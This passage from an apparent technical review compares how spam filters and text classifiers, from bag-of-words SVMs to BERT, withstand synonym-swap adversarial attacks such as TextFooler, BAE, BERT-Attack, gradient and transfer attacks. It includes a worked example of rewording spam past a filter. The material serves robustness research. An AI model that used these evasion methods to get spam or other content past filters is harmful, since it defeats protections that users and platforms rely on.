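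Random edits barely affected either filter. The attack mixed synonym swaps with other edits, and the number of words it changed may differ from the Mad-lib test, so the two experiments aren't strictly comparable. But if a bag-of-words filter with a sound baseline can withstand random edits, BERT's resistance to the Mad-lib attack is weak evidence for contextual embeddings.

### Few swaps in long emails

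A filter can also look robust because the attack changes few words. Hotoğlu, Sen and Can (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters*, trained six neural filters on three email collections. The figures below are for the Enron collection, which has 17,171 spam and 16,545 legitimate emails.

This attack is a borderline case of a model-independent swap because it used only one of the six filters, an LSTM, to choose which words to replace, and did not test the synonyms on any filter. Hotoğlu and colleagues fed each word on its own to the LSTM and recorded the probability of spam that it returned. They used these probabilities to select 3% of the words in the collection, targeting high-probability words in spam and low-probability words in legitimate emails.

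The table shows accuracy for four of the filters. The dense filter is a plain network of fully connected layers, and the CNN is a convolutional network, which detects patterns in short runs of words.

| Filter | No attack | Synonyms | Same words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 98.56% | 96.34% | 65.35% |
| Dense | 98.40% | 96.83% | 79.58% |
| CNN | 98.90% | 97.14% | 77.58% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.08% | 97.42% | 80.49% |

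Replacing the selected words with synonyms lowered each filter's score by about two points, while deleting them lowered it by 19 to 33. The selected words clearly mattered, so either the filters treated the synonyms as equivalent or the attack replaced few of the words. The second explanation is more likely, because all four filters learned their word vectors from scratch on the emails, without pre-training that might have captured which words are synonyms. Hotoğlu and colleagues also say that many selected words had no synonym, so the number of changes stayed small. They had reduced words to their stems beforehand, which may have made the words harder to find in a thesaurus.

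The accuracy figures also don't show how differently the synonym attack affected the two classes. The LSTM's errors rose from 39 to 228 in one class and fell from 58 to 19 in the other. The paper explains the additional errors as spam classified as legitimate. If so, the share of spam that the LSTM blocked fell from 98.8% to 93.0%, a bigger loss than the accuracy suggests. But the paper also reports that recall rose from 98.34% to 99.46%, which contradicts this explanation. The rise would mean that the additional errors were legitimate emails classified as spam, and that the synonyms did not help the spammer.

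One of the other two filters was DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. It scored 97.61% before any attack, slightly below the four in the table. Hotoğlu and colleagues report that its accuracy fell significantly under word-level attacks, which include deleting words and replacing them with an unknown symbol, but they describe synonym replacement as mild for the filters in general. They suggest that a pre-trained model may handle the vocabulary of a specialised domain poorly. The result suggests that pre-training alone doesn't make a filter robust.

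### Replacing the words that spam uses most

Salman and colleagues also tried a stronger attack on their 225 spam messages. They first restructured the sentences with Quillbot, a commercial paraphrasing tool, and then replaced every word on a list of the 200 most frequent spam keywords with a synonym. For example, a message that began "You may get a $750 Economic Support Payment" became "A $750 Economic Support Compensation may be available to you". The attacker needs a collection of spam to draw up the list, but no access to the filter.

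They had trained the filters on 53,286 text messages, 27% of them spam, gathered from several public sources. The table gives the share of the 225 messages that each filter caught and its false positive rate on their ordinary test set. The contextual models are BERT, its smaller copy DistilBERT, RoBERTa (BERT retrained with more data), a multilingual version of RoBERTa, and the older language model ELMo.

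| Filter | Caught before | Caught after | Points lost | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, bag-of-words with TF-IDF | 80.9% | 51.1% | 29.8 | 1.0% |
| SVM, pairs of words | 48.0% | 10.7% | 37.3 | 0.2% |
| SVM, Word2Vec | 83.1% | 76.0% | 7.1 | 1.6% |
| SVM, GloVe | 79.6% | 69.8% | 9.8 | 2.1% |
| BERT | 89.8% | 77.8% | 12.0 | 0.5% |
| ELMo | 89.3% | 77.7% | 11.6 | 0.4% |
| DistilBERT | 95.1% | 83.6% | 11.5 | 0.3% |
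| RoBERTa | 92.9% | 83.6% | 9.3 | 0.1% |
| Multilingual RoBERTa | 90.2% | 78.2% | 12.0 | 0.5% |

The bag-of-words SVM lost 67 of the 182 messages it had caught, or 37%. BERT lost 27 of 202, or 13%, and blocked fewer legitimate messages. Both filters received the same messages, and the bag-of-words filter worked before the attack, so this is the comparison that the Mad-lib experiment was meant to provide. The same bag-of-words filter had lost only four messages to random edits, so the choice of words to replace accounted for most of the difference.

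A few of the filters in this study lost no recall, but a filter can keep its recall and still have a high false positive rate. With Word2Vec features, a one-class SVM, which learns from spam alone, caught 87.5% of the spam before the attack and 88.9% after it. It also blocked 76% of the legitimate messages in the test set, and a filter that blocks nearly everything is unusable even though it is hard to evade.

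### Pre-trained vectors without context

BERT and static embeddings both did better than the bag-of-words. The Word2Vec SVM lost 16 of its 187 messages, or 9%, a smaller share than BERT lost. Word2Vec's advantage over word counts probably comes from pre-training, which tends to give near-synonyms such as "payment" and "compensation" similar vectors before the filter is trained on any spam labels. It can't come from encoding the surrounding words, because Word2Vec's static embeddings give a word the same vector in every context.

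Filters that count pairs of words take some context into account, since they count "free entry" and "free tonight" separately. But context made these filters more fragile because they don't represent similarity between words, and changing one word in the middle of a sentence changes two pairs. After the swaps, the word-pair filter missed 78% of the messages it had previously caught. With three-word sequences, the loss was 96%, as the share of messages caught fell from 28.9% to 1.3%.

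Salman and colleagues also trained at least two versions of some networks, using word vectors that started from random values in some versions and pre-trained static vectors in others. This comes closer to isolating the effect of pre-training, because the rest of the network stays the same. A TCN is a convolutional network that covers longer stretches of text, and the network in the last row is a CNN combined with a recurrent network that reads in both directions. The figures are the percentage points of recall that each version lost when the text was reworded.

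| Network | Random start | Pre-trained, kept fixed | Pre-trained, then adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 23.5 | 24.0 (GloVe) | not tested |
| TCN | 12.5 | 9.3 (Word2Vec) | 10.7 (Word2Vec) |
| CNN with recurrent network | 11.1 | 1.8 (Word2Vec) | 5.8 (Word2Vec) |

Pre-trained vectors helped in two of the three networks and made no difference in the CNN. The architecture also mattered, since the TCN with random vectors lost about half as many points as the CNN with GloVe. Both networks that used Word2Vec lost less when the vectors were kept fixed than when they were adjusted during training. This would fit the idea that training on the spam labels moves the vectors of synonyms further apart, but the differences are small.

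The combined network with fixed Word2Vec vectors caught 85.8% of the reworded messages, more than any of the BERT-style models, with a false positive rate of 0.7%. A filter can therefore withstand this attack without a contextual encoder like BERT. Context may still matter, because this network uses word order and builds its own representation of context from the static vectors as it learns to classify spam.

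These results do not establish that static embeddings are better. The Word2Vec SVM blocked three times as many legitimate messages as BERT, and BERT might have caught more of the reworded spam with a threshold that blocked as many. The samples are small, so the gap between 16 and 27 lost messages could partly be chance. Quillbot also changed the order of words, which affects BERT's output but not a bag-of-words or an average of static vectors. Some of BERT's 12-point loss may therefore come from the reordering instead of the synonyms.

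The baselines are a bigger concern. RoBERTa caught 92.9% of the 225 messages before the attack but only 37% of the spam in the ordinary test set. An LSTM with random word vectors showed the opposite pattern, catching 75.1% of the 225 messages and 96% of the spam in its test set. The LSTM's test set contained 3,758 spam messages and RoBERTa's 1,665, so the two evidently did not use the same split of the data. This makes it hard to compare the final recall of the two filters, though comparing each filter's recall before and after the attack avoids most of the problem.

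On this evidence, pre-trained static vectors provide most of BERT's advantage over word counts. The contextual models' remaining advantage is that they often caught more spam before the synonym swaps, at lower false positive rates, and so still caught more after similar losses.

### The same swaps against different BERT filters

The largest gap between BERT and word counts comes from *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, a follow-up by the same group and a fourth author. It uses a newer collection of 67,010 text messages, 39% of them spam. The researchers trained seven filters on it and tested filters that others had published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

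The word-replacement attack changed only the 500 most frequent keywords in the spam. It replaced each with one of its nearest neighbours in a "context-aware" word vector space, and left web addresses, email addresses and phone numbers alone. Nearest neighbours aren't always synonyms, so this attack may change the meaning more often than one based on a thesaurus.

It's less clear whether the attack used any filter to choose the replacements. The paper describes an attacker who can submit messages and see the predictions, and it defines an attack as a search that stops once it finds a successful example. But it doesn't name the filter that the search targeted, if there was one, and when the researchers tested a retrained filter, they reused adversarial messages they had generated earlier. One public filter also caught more spam after the attack than before, which would be strange if the search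 had targeted that filter. It is therefore best to treat the attack as model-independent for most of the filters, though one unnamed filter may have guided it.

The researchers' own filters gave the following results. Random forest and LightGBM each combine many decision trees, and fastText builds its features from words and word fragments. The LSTM and CNN started from random word vectors.

| Filter | Caught before | Caught after | False positive rate |
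|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, bag-of-words | 76.8% | 13.5% | 0.28% |
| Random forest, bag-of-words | 61.7% | 13.5% | 0.32% |
| LightGBM, bag-of-words | 62.8% | 9.7% | 0.42% |
| fastText | 96.9% | 70.7% | 0.34% |
| CNN | 85.5% | 41.3% | 1.82% |
| LSTM | 93.9% | 72.7% | 2.90% |
| BERT | 99.0% | 97.2% | 0.30% |

The synonym swaps made the bag-of-words SVM miss more than four fifths of the messages it had caught, while BERT missed about 2%. The two classifiers have almost the same false positive rate on unmodified messages, so a difference in thresholds can't explain the gap. Of the spam experiments, this one comes closest to the standard of evidence that the claim about contextual embeddings requires. However, replacing characters with lookalikes cut BERT's recall to 41.3%.

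The BERT in this test was also small, with 4 layers and 28.8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about a quarter as many as base BERT. The researchers fine-tuned it for one pass through the training set of spam and legitimate messages.

The public filters did much worse, although they belong to the same family of models.

| Public filter | Caught before | Caught after |
|---|---|---|
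| ngadou (BERT) | 94.1% | 52.0% |
| wesley (BERT) | 85.2% | 62.5% |
| sureshs (DistilBERT) | 92.9% | 69.1% |
| satish860 | 96.4% | 72.4% |
| maria (RoBERTa) | 99.7% | 76.0% |
| maria (DistilBERT) | 97.7% | 79.8% |
| mrm8488 (a very small BERT) | 78.3% | 85.2% |

Six of the seven lost between 18 and 42 points. Three commercial messaging apps lost between 7 and 17, but the researchers could not see what kind of model the apps used. The LSTM that the researchers trained themselves lost 21 points. A spam filter built on a BERT-style encoder can therefore be as sensitive to word replacement as an older network without pre-training.

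The most obvious difference between the public filters and the robust BERT is their training data. The researchers trained their own filters on messages from the same collection as the attacked spam. They did not know what data the public filters were trained on, and suspect that some of it was old. Spammers often send many variants of one message, so the researchers' training set may have contained differently worded versions of the attacked messages. A filter trained on spam containing both "claim your prize" and "claim your award" would have learned to treat both as spam, even without pre-training.

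The BERT filter's training data and contextual encoder may together explain why it kept its recall. Neither is a full explanation alone, because the SVM, CNN and LSTM learned from the same messages and lost far more than BERT, and the public filters also had contextual encoders. BERT could have learned from the training data which differences in wording don't matter for spam, and its pre-trained encoder could have helped it apply this to words that were rare in that data.

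The researchers analysed 200 spam messages that the public filters missed, and their findings fit this account. Most of the messages were promotional and had few obvious signs of spam. The researchers suggest that the filters rely too much on easily identifiable keywords. If a classification head depends on the direction in which "prize" differs from "award", as in the earlier example with two heads, swapping the words can change the label even when the encoder keeps the two messages close together.

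The researchers' BERT caught 910 of 913 messages from Smishtank, a separate collection of fraudulent texts reported by the public, which makes it less likely that the model had only memorised its training messages. The researchers used a sentence encoder to compare each Smishtank message with its closest match among the spam in their own collection. Only 15% had a cosine similarity above 0.8, so few were near-copies, but 93% were above 0.5, so most dealt with familiar themes. The researchers did not apply the word replacements to the Smishtank messages.

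The baselines in this study have a problem similar to the one in the Mad-lib experiment, though much less severe. The paper describes the attacked messages as a random sample of spam from the test set, so before the attack each filter should have caught about the same share of the sample as of all the spam in the test set. But the bag-of-words SVM caught 90.5% of the spam in the test set and 76.8% of the sample, the random forest caught 86.5% and 61.7%, and the public RoBERTa filter caught 68.2% and 99.7%. With a sample of 300 messages, the size the paper gives, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than four or five points, so the sample must differ from the rest of the test set in some way the paper doesn't explain.

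The main result still holds despite this, because the SVM caught 76.8% of the sample before the attack and the swaps lowered that by 63 points. In the Mad-lib test, the bag-of-words filter caught only 21.5% of the held-out spam before any swaps, and the TF-IDF filter caught 0.3%. The unexplained difference makes the size of the gap less certain, since the attacked messages may have been unusually hard for filters that count words.

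The study also leaves open whether context was necessary. None of the seven filters used pre-trained static vectors, although these had done about as well as BERT in the group's earlier experiment. Training an SVM on Word2Vec features from the same 57,018 messages, then attacking it with the same replacements, would show how much of BERT's 97.2% depends on context.

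## Swaps chosen by querying the classifier

An attacker who can query a classifier and see its scores can try many rewrites of a text and use the most damaging one. This is a harder test than random swaps. Let S(x) be the set of rewrites of a text x that the attack allows, and m(x′) the margin of a rewrite, counted as positive while the label is still correct. Random swaps show how often m(x′) is negative for a typical rewrite. An attacker who searches needs only

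min m(x′) < 0, over all x′ in S(x)

Word substitution can produce many versions of even a short text. If ten words in a message have five synonyms each, the attacker can keep each word or replace it with any of its five synonyms, which gives 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, versions.

An invented example shows how much searching for damaging swaps helps a spammer, even when the filter's average stability is unchanged. Suppose the effects of synonyms on the filter's score are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the effects of several swaps add up, and a spam message gets through if its score falls by at least 1. If the spammer replaces eight words at random, the total change has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √8 = 0.28, and about one attempt in 5,000 gets through. If the spammer instead tests ten synonyms for each word and keeps the most damaging, using 80 queries,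 each swap lowers the score by 0.154 on average. The average total drop is then 1.23, and about nine messages in ten get through.

An attack can't practically test 60 million versions of a text on a classifier, so it uses shortcuts to choose which ones to try. It can miss a version that would have fooled the classifier, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy against the best choice of allowed swaps.

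### TextFooler step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, which many later studies use as a baseline. The attacker sees the classifier's probability for each label but not its weights or training data. The program first measures the importance of each word w by deleting it and recording how much the probability of the correct label Y falls:

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

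If deleting a word changes the label, the program adds the rise in the new label's probability to that word's importance score. It then sorts the words by importance and drops stop words such as "the" and "when".

The program starts with the most important word and lists up to 50 neighbours whose cosine similarity to it is at least 0.7 in counter-fitted vectors, the static embeddings adjusted to separate synonyms from antonyms. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech, then those that change the sentence too much, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate model that turns sentences into vectors. It tests the remaining candidates on the classifier. If any change the label, the program keeps whichever of those leaves the sentence most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct label's probability the most, and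 moves on to the next word.

Suppose a filter gives "Claim your free prize today" a 0.96 probability of being spam and blocks anything above 0.5. The scores in this example are invented.

| Word deleted | Probability of spam | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| claim | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| your | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| free | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| prize | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| today | 0.94 | 0.02 |

The program skips "your" because it is a stop word and starts with "prize". It discards "prized" because it is the wrong part of speech and "jackpot" because it changes the sentence vector too much, which leaves three candidates.

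| Word | Candidates and resulting probability | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| prize | award 0.83, trophy 0.90, reward 0.74 | reward |
| free | complimentary 0.58, gratis 0.66 | complimentary |
| claim | request 0.47, demand 0.41 | request |

Both candidates for "claim" change the label. The program chooses "request" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original, although "demand" lowers the probability further. The filter now delivers "Request your complimentary reward today". The attack used 13 queries: one for the original message, five for the deletions and seven for the candidates.

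### Other ways to propose words

Ranking words by deletion wastes effort when the most important word has no damaging synonym. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) combines the importance of each word with the damage its best synonym does. Their attack, PWWS, takes synonyms from WordNet and also replaces names with other names of the same kind.

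Two later attacks use BERT to propose replacements. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) feeds the text to pre-trained BERT and takes its most likely predictions at the position of the targeted word. It leaves the word visible because, if "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", BERT could just as easily propose "dog". For a word that BERT splits into pieces, it combines predictions for the pieces and keeps the most natural combinations.

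*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) masks the word and uses BERT to fill the gap. Opposites often fit the same gap, so BAE relies on filters to remove candidates that change the meaning. BAE can also insert words, but only its replacement mode, BAE-R, is a word substitution attack.

| Attack | Ranks words by | Candidates | Filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Score lost on deletion | Neighbours in counter-fitted vectors | Part of speech, sentence similarity |
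| PWWS | Importance and effect of best synonym | WordNet synonyms, similar names | Few |
| BERT-Attack | Score lost on masking | BERT's predictions, word visible | Stop words, antonyms (for sentiment), sentence similarity |
| BAE-R | Score lost on deletion | BERT's predictions, word hidden | Part of speech, sentence similarity |

In TextAttack, a software library of published attacks, the filter for PWWS only rules out replacing stop words and changing the same word twice. A looser filter enlarges S(x), which makes an attack more likely to succeed but also more likely to change the text's meaning.

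### BERT beside older networks

Jin and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned base BERT, a CNN and an LSTM on 1,000 texts from each of five data sets. MR, IMDB and Yelp contain positive and negative reviews, AG News sorts articles into four topics, and Fake News separates real articles from false ones. The last column gives the average number of queries per text.

| Data set (average words) | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries |
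|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (20) | CNN | 78.0% | 2.8% | 14.3% | 123 |
| | LSTM | 80.7% | 3.1% | 14.9% | 126 |
| | BERT | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News (43) | CNN | 91.5% | 1.5% | 15.2% | 228 |
| | LSTM | 91.3% | 3.8% | 18.6% | 273 |
| | BERT | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp (152) | CNN | 93.8% | 1.1% | 8.3% | 487 |
| | LSTM | 96.0% | 2.1% | 10.6% | 629 |
| | BERT | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
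| IMDB (215) | CNN | 89.2% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 524 |
| | LSTM | 89.8% | 0.3% | 5.1% | 666 |
| | BERT | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake News (885) | CNN | 96.7% | 15.9% | 11.0% | 3,367 |
| | LSTM | 94.0% | 16.4% | 10.1% | 3,343 |
| | BERT | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

BERT was slightly harder to fool than the LSTM on every data set, keeping 3 to 13 percentage points more accuracy. The attacker had to change 12% to 31% more of the words and make about 30% more queries, or 70% more on IMDB. The attack still succeeded on 80% to 93% of the texts that BERT had classified correctly.

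The CNN and LSTM started from pre-trained GloVe vectors, a comparison missing from the larger of the two text-message studies. BERT's advantage here therefore can't come simply from having pre-trained word vectors. It could come from context, from BERT's much larger size or from its higher clean accuracy, which may go with wider margins.

The results also depend heavily on the number of swaps. Hsieh and colleagues, who allowed one synonym per Yelp review, fooled BERT 6% of the time and the LSTM 27% of the time. With TextFooler on Yelp, which allows as many swaps as needed, the rates were 93% and 98%.

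Jin and colleagues tested the ranking step's contribution by randomly selecting which words to replace. They kept everything else the same, including the share of words changed and the use of queries to choose each synonym. BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3% on MR and from 12.5% to 80.8% on AG News. Most of the damage therefore came from choosing which words to replace, much as the spam keyword list did far more damage than random edits.

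Ranking words by importance matters less if the attacker can change more of them. On MultiNLI, BERT-Attack changed 8.8% of the words and lowered accuracy to 7.9% when it started with the most important ones. When it took words in random order, it changed 12.2% of them and lowered accuracy to 20.2%.

### An advantage that depends on the attack

Garg and Ramakrishnan repeated the comparison with TextFooler and BAE-R on seven data sets. MPQA contains short opinion phrases, Subj separates subjective from objective sentences, and TREC sorts questions by type. The figures are accuracy under attack, in percent.

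| Data set | TextFooler: LSTM | CNN | BERT | BAE-R: LSTM | CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 31.0 | 42.0 | 30.0 | 21.0 | 16.0 | 36.0 |
| Yelp | 28.0 | 36.0 | 27.0 | 20.0 | 23.0 | 31.0 |
| IMDB | 20.0 | 31.0 | 32.0 | 22.0 | 23.0 | 46.0 |
| MR | 25.5 | 21.2 | 30.7 | 24.2 | 20.8 | 44.1 |
| MPQA | 48.5 | 48.8 | 36.2 | 45.7 | 44.4 | 43.9 |
| Subj | 58.5 | 58.9 | 69.5 | 50.2 | 51.0 | 77.2 |
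| TREC | 42.4 | 47.6 | 42.8 | 32.4 | 29.6 | 37.2 |

Garg and Ramakrishnan conclude that BERT is more robust than the other two classifiers. Their BAE-R results support this, as BERT kept the most accuracy on six of the seven data sets. Under TextFooler, BERT came first on only three and last on three. On MPQA, TextFooler succeeded 60% of the time against BERT and 46% against the LSTM. The one-point accuracy gaps on Amazon and Yelp mean little, since the whole-number scores there suggest small test samples, but the accuracy gap on MPQA is 12 points.

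BAE-R did more damage than TextFooler in 13 of the 14 tests on the LSTM and CNN, but in only one of the seven on BERT. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that a BERT classifier shares much of its representation with the BERT that proposes the words, so the proposals may not change its internal vectors enough. If so, part of BERT's advantage under BAE-R applies only to swaps that BERT itself rates as likely, and an attacker can avoid it by taking candidate words from another source.

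Substitute words proposed by BERT can still defeat a BERT classifier when the attacker is less strict about which ones to accept. BERT-Attack lowered the classifier's accuracy to 5.1% on Yelp and 11.4% on IMDB, slightly below TextFooler's results. It lowered an LSTM's accuracy to 1.1% and 10.2% on the same data sets, so BERT was four points more accurate than the LSTM on Yelp and about one point more accurate on IMDB.

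### A 2026 attack and tests on newer encoders

Greedy attacks fix one swap before trying the next, so they can miss swaps that work only in combination. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, use a genetic algorithm instead. Their program, GAversary, keeps a population of rewrites, each stored as a list of word changes. It favours rewrites that bring the classifier closer to a mistake, randomly mixes the changes from two parent rewrites, and then adds a new swap to each result.

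To make a new swap, the program picks a word that isn't a stop word and looks at up to four words on either side. It uses static vectors to find words that fit that context, then keeps the one that most lowers the score of the correct label. It doesn't check part of speech or sentence similarity.

Singh and colleagues compared GAversary with BAE and with A2T, an attack that uses gradients to rank words. The three attack columns give accuracy under each attack, and the last two columns describe GAversary.

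| Data set | Classifier | Clean | BAE | A2T | GAversary | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | CNN | 76.8% | 27.6% | 44.3% | 5.8% | 21.4% | 92 |
| | LSTM | 77.9% | 25.0% | 38.6% | 7.0% | 20.4% | 89 |
| | BERT | 84.2% | 36.5% | 59.8% | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |
| AG News | CNN | 91.6% | 73.9% | 82.2% | 56.9% | 13.1% | 204 |
| | LSTM | 91.6% | 73.5% | 77.5% | 62.1% | 12.7% | 205 |
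| | BERT | 95.1% | 81.6% | 82.9% | 73.2% | 12.3% | 218 |

BERT kept the most accuracy in all six comparisons. Against GAversary, its lead over the LSTM was 12.5 points on MR and 11.1 on AG News, similar to the larger gaps in Jin's results. The query counts are puzzling, however, because under the paper's settings the first population needs 20 × 5 = 100 new swaps, and each involves testing several words on the classifier.

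GAversary isn't clearly stronger than TextFooler, the attack from 2019. On MR, TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy to 11.5% while changing fewer words than GAversary. On AG News, TextFooler lowered it to 12.5%, while GAversary lowered it only to 73.2%. Singh and colleagues didn't include TextFooler in their comparison.

An attack's strength also depends heavily on its settings. BAE left BERT with 81.6% accuracy on AG News in Singh's test, but with 13.0% in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021). Both groups used BERT classifiers from the TextAttack library. The average similarity between original and attacked texts was 0.93 in Singh's test and 0.75 in Guo's, so Singh's stricter limit on changes in meaning probably explains much of the gap. Comparisons between classifiers within one study are therefore more reliable than comparisons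 across studies.

TextFooler lowered the accuracy of a fine-tuned BERT from 78.0% to 26.0% on one task in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025).

*Modeling the Attack* (2025) trained ModernBERT, a more recent encoder, to detect machine-written text, using both original and attacked examples. Synonym replacement lowered the detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a machine-written text above a human-written one, to 0.962. Under a mixture of word-level attacks, it caught only 53.3% of machine-written texts at a false positive rate of 1%. Even if the attacker chose the words without querying the detector, a newer encoder and training on attacked texts did not keep its recall high.

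### The cost in queries

TextFooler makes one query per word before it tests any replacements. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) proposes other ways to select words because the number of these initial queries grows with the length of the text. Testing candidate replacements takes more queries. Against BERT, TextFooler used about eight queries per word on the short MR reviews and five on IMDB and Fake News. At eight per word, a typical 14.5-word text message from the Mad-lib experiment would take about 120 queries.

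Attacks differ widely in how many queries they need. On IMDB, Li and colleagues report an average of 454 for BERT-Attack, 1,134 for TextFooler and 6,493 for an earlier genetic algorithm, which still left BERT with 45.7% accuracy. The ranking can also change with the data. In *WADBERT* (2026), a study of a BERT-based detector of website attacks, TextFooler needed more queries than BAE-R on one collection of web requests and fewer on another.

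A limit on queries could therefore protect a filter from some searches, particularly on long emails. Hiding the score also helps. Deleting one word rarely changes the label, so an attacker who sees only labels would give most words the same importance. Researchers have also developed attacks that need only labels. *LBA* (2026) defines the task as finding the most fluent and similar rewrite that changes the label within a fixed budget of queries.

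### What gradients add

An attacker with the classifier's weights can compute gradients, but there are no words in between "prize" and "award", so the attacker can't simply move a short distance in the most damaging direction. Guo and colleagues get around this by replacing each word with a mixture. For every position, they keep a probability πⱼ for each piece j in the vocabulary, and feed the classifier the average vector

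e(π) = Σ πⱼ e(j)

where e(j) is the input vector of piece j. For a text of 50 pieces and a vocabulary of 30,000, this gives 1.5 million numbers to adjust. They use gradients to minimise

margin loss + λ₁ × unnaturalness + λ₂ × (1 − similarity)

The margin loss falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label. A language model measures how unnatural the text is, contextual vectors measure its similarity to the original, and two constants λ weight these two measures. Random noise during the search pushes the mixtures towards single words. After the search, the program draws up to 100 actual texts from the probabilities and stops when one fools the classifier.

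Guo and colleagues' attack lowered BERT's accuracy to 2.5% on AG News, 3.0% on IMDB and 4.7% on Yelp, compared with 10.6%, 11.4% and 5.1% for BERT-Attack in Li's experiments. Gradient access thus removed most of the remaining accuracy on AG News and IMDB. But part of this gain may come from a looser choice of words, because Guo and colleagues use no synonym list and only penalise changes of meaning. In one of their examples, "accession talks with Turkey" became "accession talks with Barcelona".

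A2T uses gradients only to rank words and takes its candidate replacements from counter-fitted vectors. In Singh's test on MR, it needed 18 queries per text against BERT, compared with 63 for BAE, but it left BERT with 59.8% accuracy, compared with 36.5% under BAE. In the 2025 transfer-learning study, A2T lowered BERT's accuracy from 78.0% to 58.2%, while TextFooler lowered the same classifier's accuracy to 26.0%. Gradients can save the attacker queries, but the permitted replacements can matter more for success. *WADBERT*, however, reports that its detector was particularly weak against a variant of A2T that uses words proposed by a language model.

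### Swaps found on another model

A spammer who can't query a filter many times can train a similar classifier, attack it, and send the resulting texts to the filter. Jin and colleagues tested this by giving one model's successful adversarial texts to another. Li and colleagues did the same with BERT-Attack, and *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) reports the same test with a local search. The table gives the second model's accuracy on the transferred texts, so lower figures mean better transfer. SST-2 contains short film-review sentences.

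| Study | Data set | Made on LSTM, tested on BERT | Made on BERT, tested on LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | IMDB | 87.9% | 85.1% |
| Li and colleagues | IMDB | 83% | 78% |
| *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* | IMDB | 77.5% | 79.4% |
| | SST-2 | 64.3% | 59.1% |
| | SNLI | 58.9% | 49.7% |

BERT kept 87.9% accuracy on IMDB reviews that TextFooler had rewritten to fool the LSTM, but 13.6% when TextFooler queried BERT directly. One reason is that TextFooler stops as soon as the model it is querying makes a mistake, so the rewrite may only just fool that model. Rewrites transferred better between models on short texts. Jin and colleagues conclude that rewrites made against BERT transfer best, but their figures don't generally support this. On IMDB, rewrites made against the LSTM lowered the CNN's accuracy to 74.9%, compared with 84.1% for those made against BERT.

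Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, ran a larger test with 63 models. They attacked each model with PWWS on AG News and recorded how often the examples that fooled it also fooled the others. Examples made on LSTMs fooled other LSTMs 44.8% of the time and BERT-family models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) 19.0% of the time. Examples made on BERT-family models fooled other BERT-family models 39.6% of the time. An attacker who correctly guesses what kind of encoder a filter uses therefore roughly doubles the chance that an example works.

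This study also suggests that context may not fully explain BERT's advantage. Averaged over all sources, transferred examples fooled models with randomly initialised word vectors 41.5% of the time, compared with 41.3% for Word2Vec, 38.4% for GloVe and 21.0% for the BERT family. Pre-trained static vectors barely helped, unlike in the text-message experiment. ELMo also produces contextual vectors, but it did much worse than BERT, with examples from other types of model fooling it 30% to 41% of the time. Yuan and colleagues found that the way a model splits text into pieces affected transfer more than its architecture or word vectors did, so some of BERT's resistance may come from splitting words into fragments.

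They then looked for replacements that work on any text. For each pair of word and synonym, they measured how much the swap harmed a group of six models, averaged over the training texts, and used the results to make a ranked list of rules for each label. An attacker can apply the list without querying the target. They also made a simpler list from word statistics alone, which pairs words with synonyms that occur more often under other labels. All the attacks could change up to 30% of the words. The figures are attack success rates.

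| Data set | Classifier | Word statistics | Rules from six models | PWWS | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | LSTM | 45.1% | 75.9% | 64.1% | 80.7% |
| | CNN | 39.7% | 75.1% | 76.1% | 88.7% |
| | BERT | 19.7% | 33.0% | 33.2% | 65.5% |
| MR | LSTM | 87.3% | 95.3% | 95.2% | 97.4% |
| | CNN | 84.3% | 89.1% | 93.5% | 96.6% |
| | BERT | 45.1% | 58.3% | 78.5% | 92.8% |

BERT's lead over the older networks is much larger here than under TextFooler, but it shrinks as the search improves. On MR, the attack based on word statistics fooled BERT about half as often as it fooled the LSTM, while the genetic algorithm fooled BERT 92.8% of the time and the LSTM 97.4%. On AG News, PWWS made 178 queries per text and did no better against BERT than the rules that made no queries, but the genetic algorithm succeeded twice as often as PWWS with about 500 queries. A low success rate for one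 attack can therefore be due to a weak search rather than a stable classifier.

The rules also worked on XLNet, another pre-trained contextual model, which was not used to find them. On SNLI, they fooled XLNet 68.4% of the time without any queries, while TextFooler fooled it 67.7% of the time with about 24 queries per text.

An attacker can also combine transfer with a few queries. If each transferred example had an independent 18% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 12 would work is 1 − 0.82¹² = 91%. In practice the chances aren't independent, because some texts are harder to attack than others, but Guo and colleagues show that repeated attempts work. They prepared their mixtures on GPT-2, a model that generates text, then sampled up to 1,000 rewrites of each text and tried them on a fine-tuned BERT until one changed the label.

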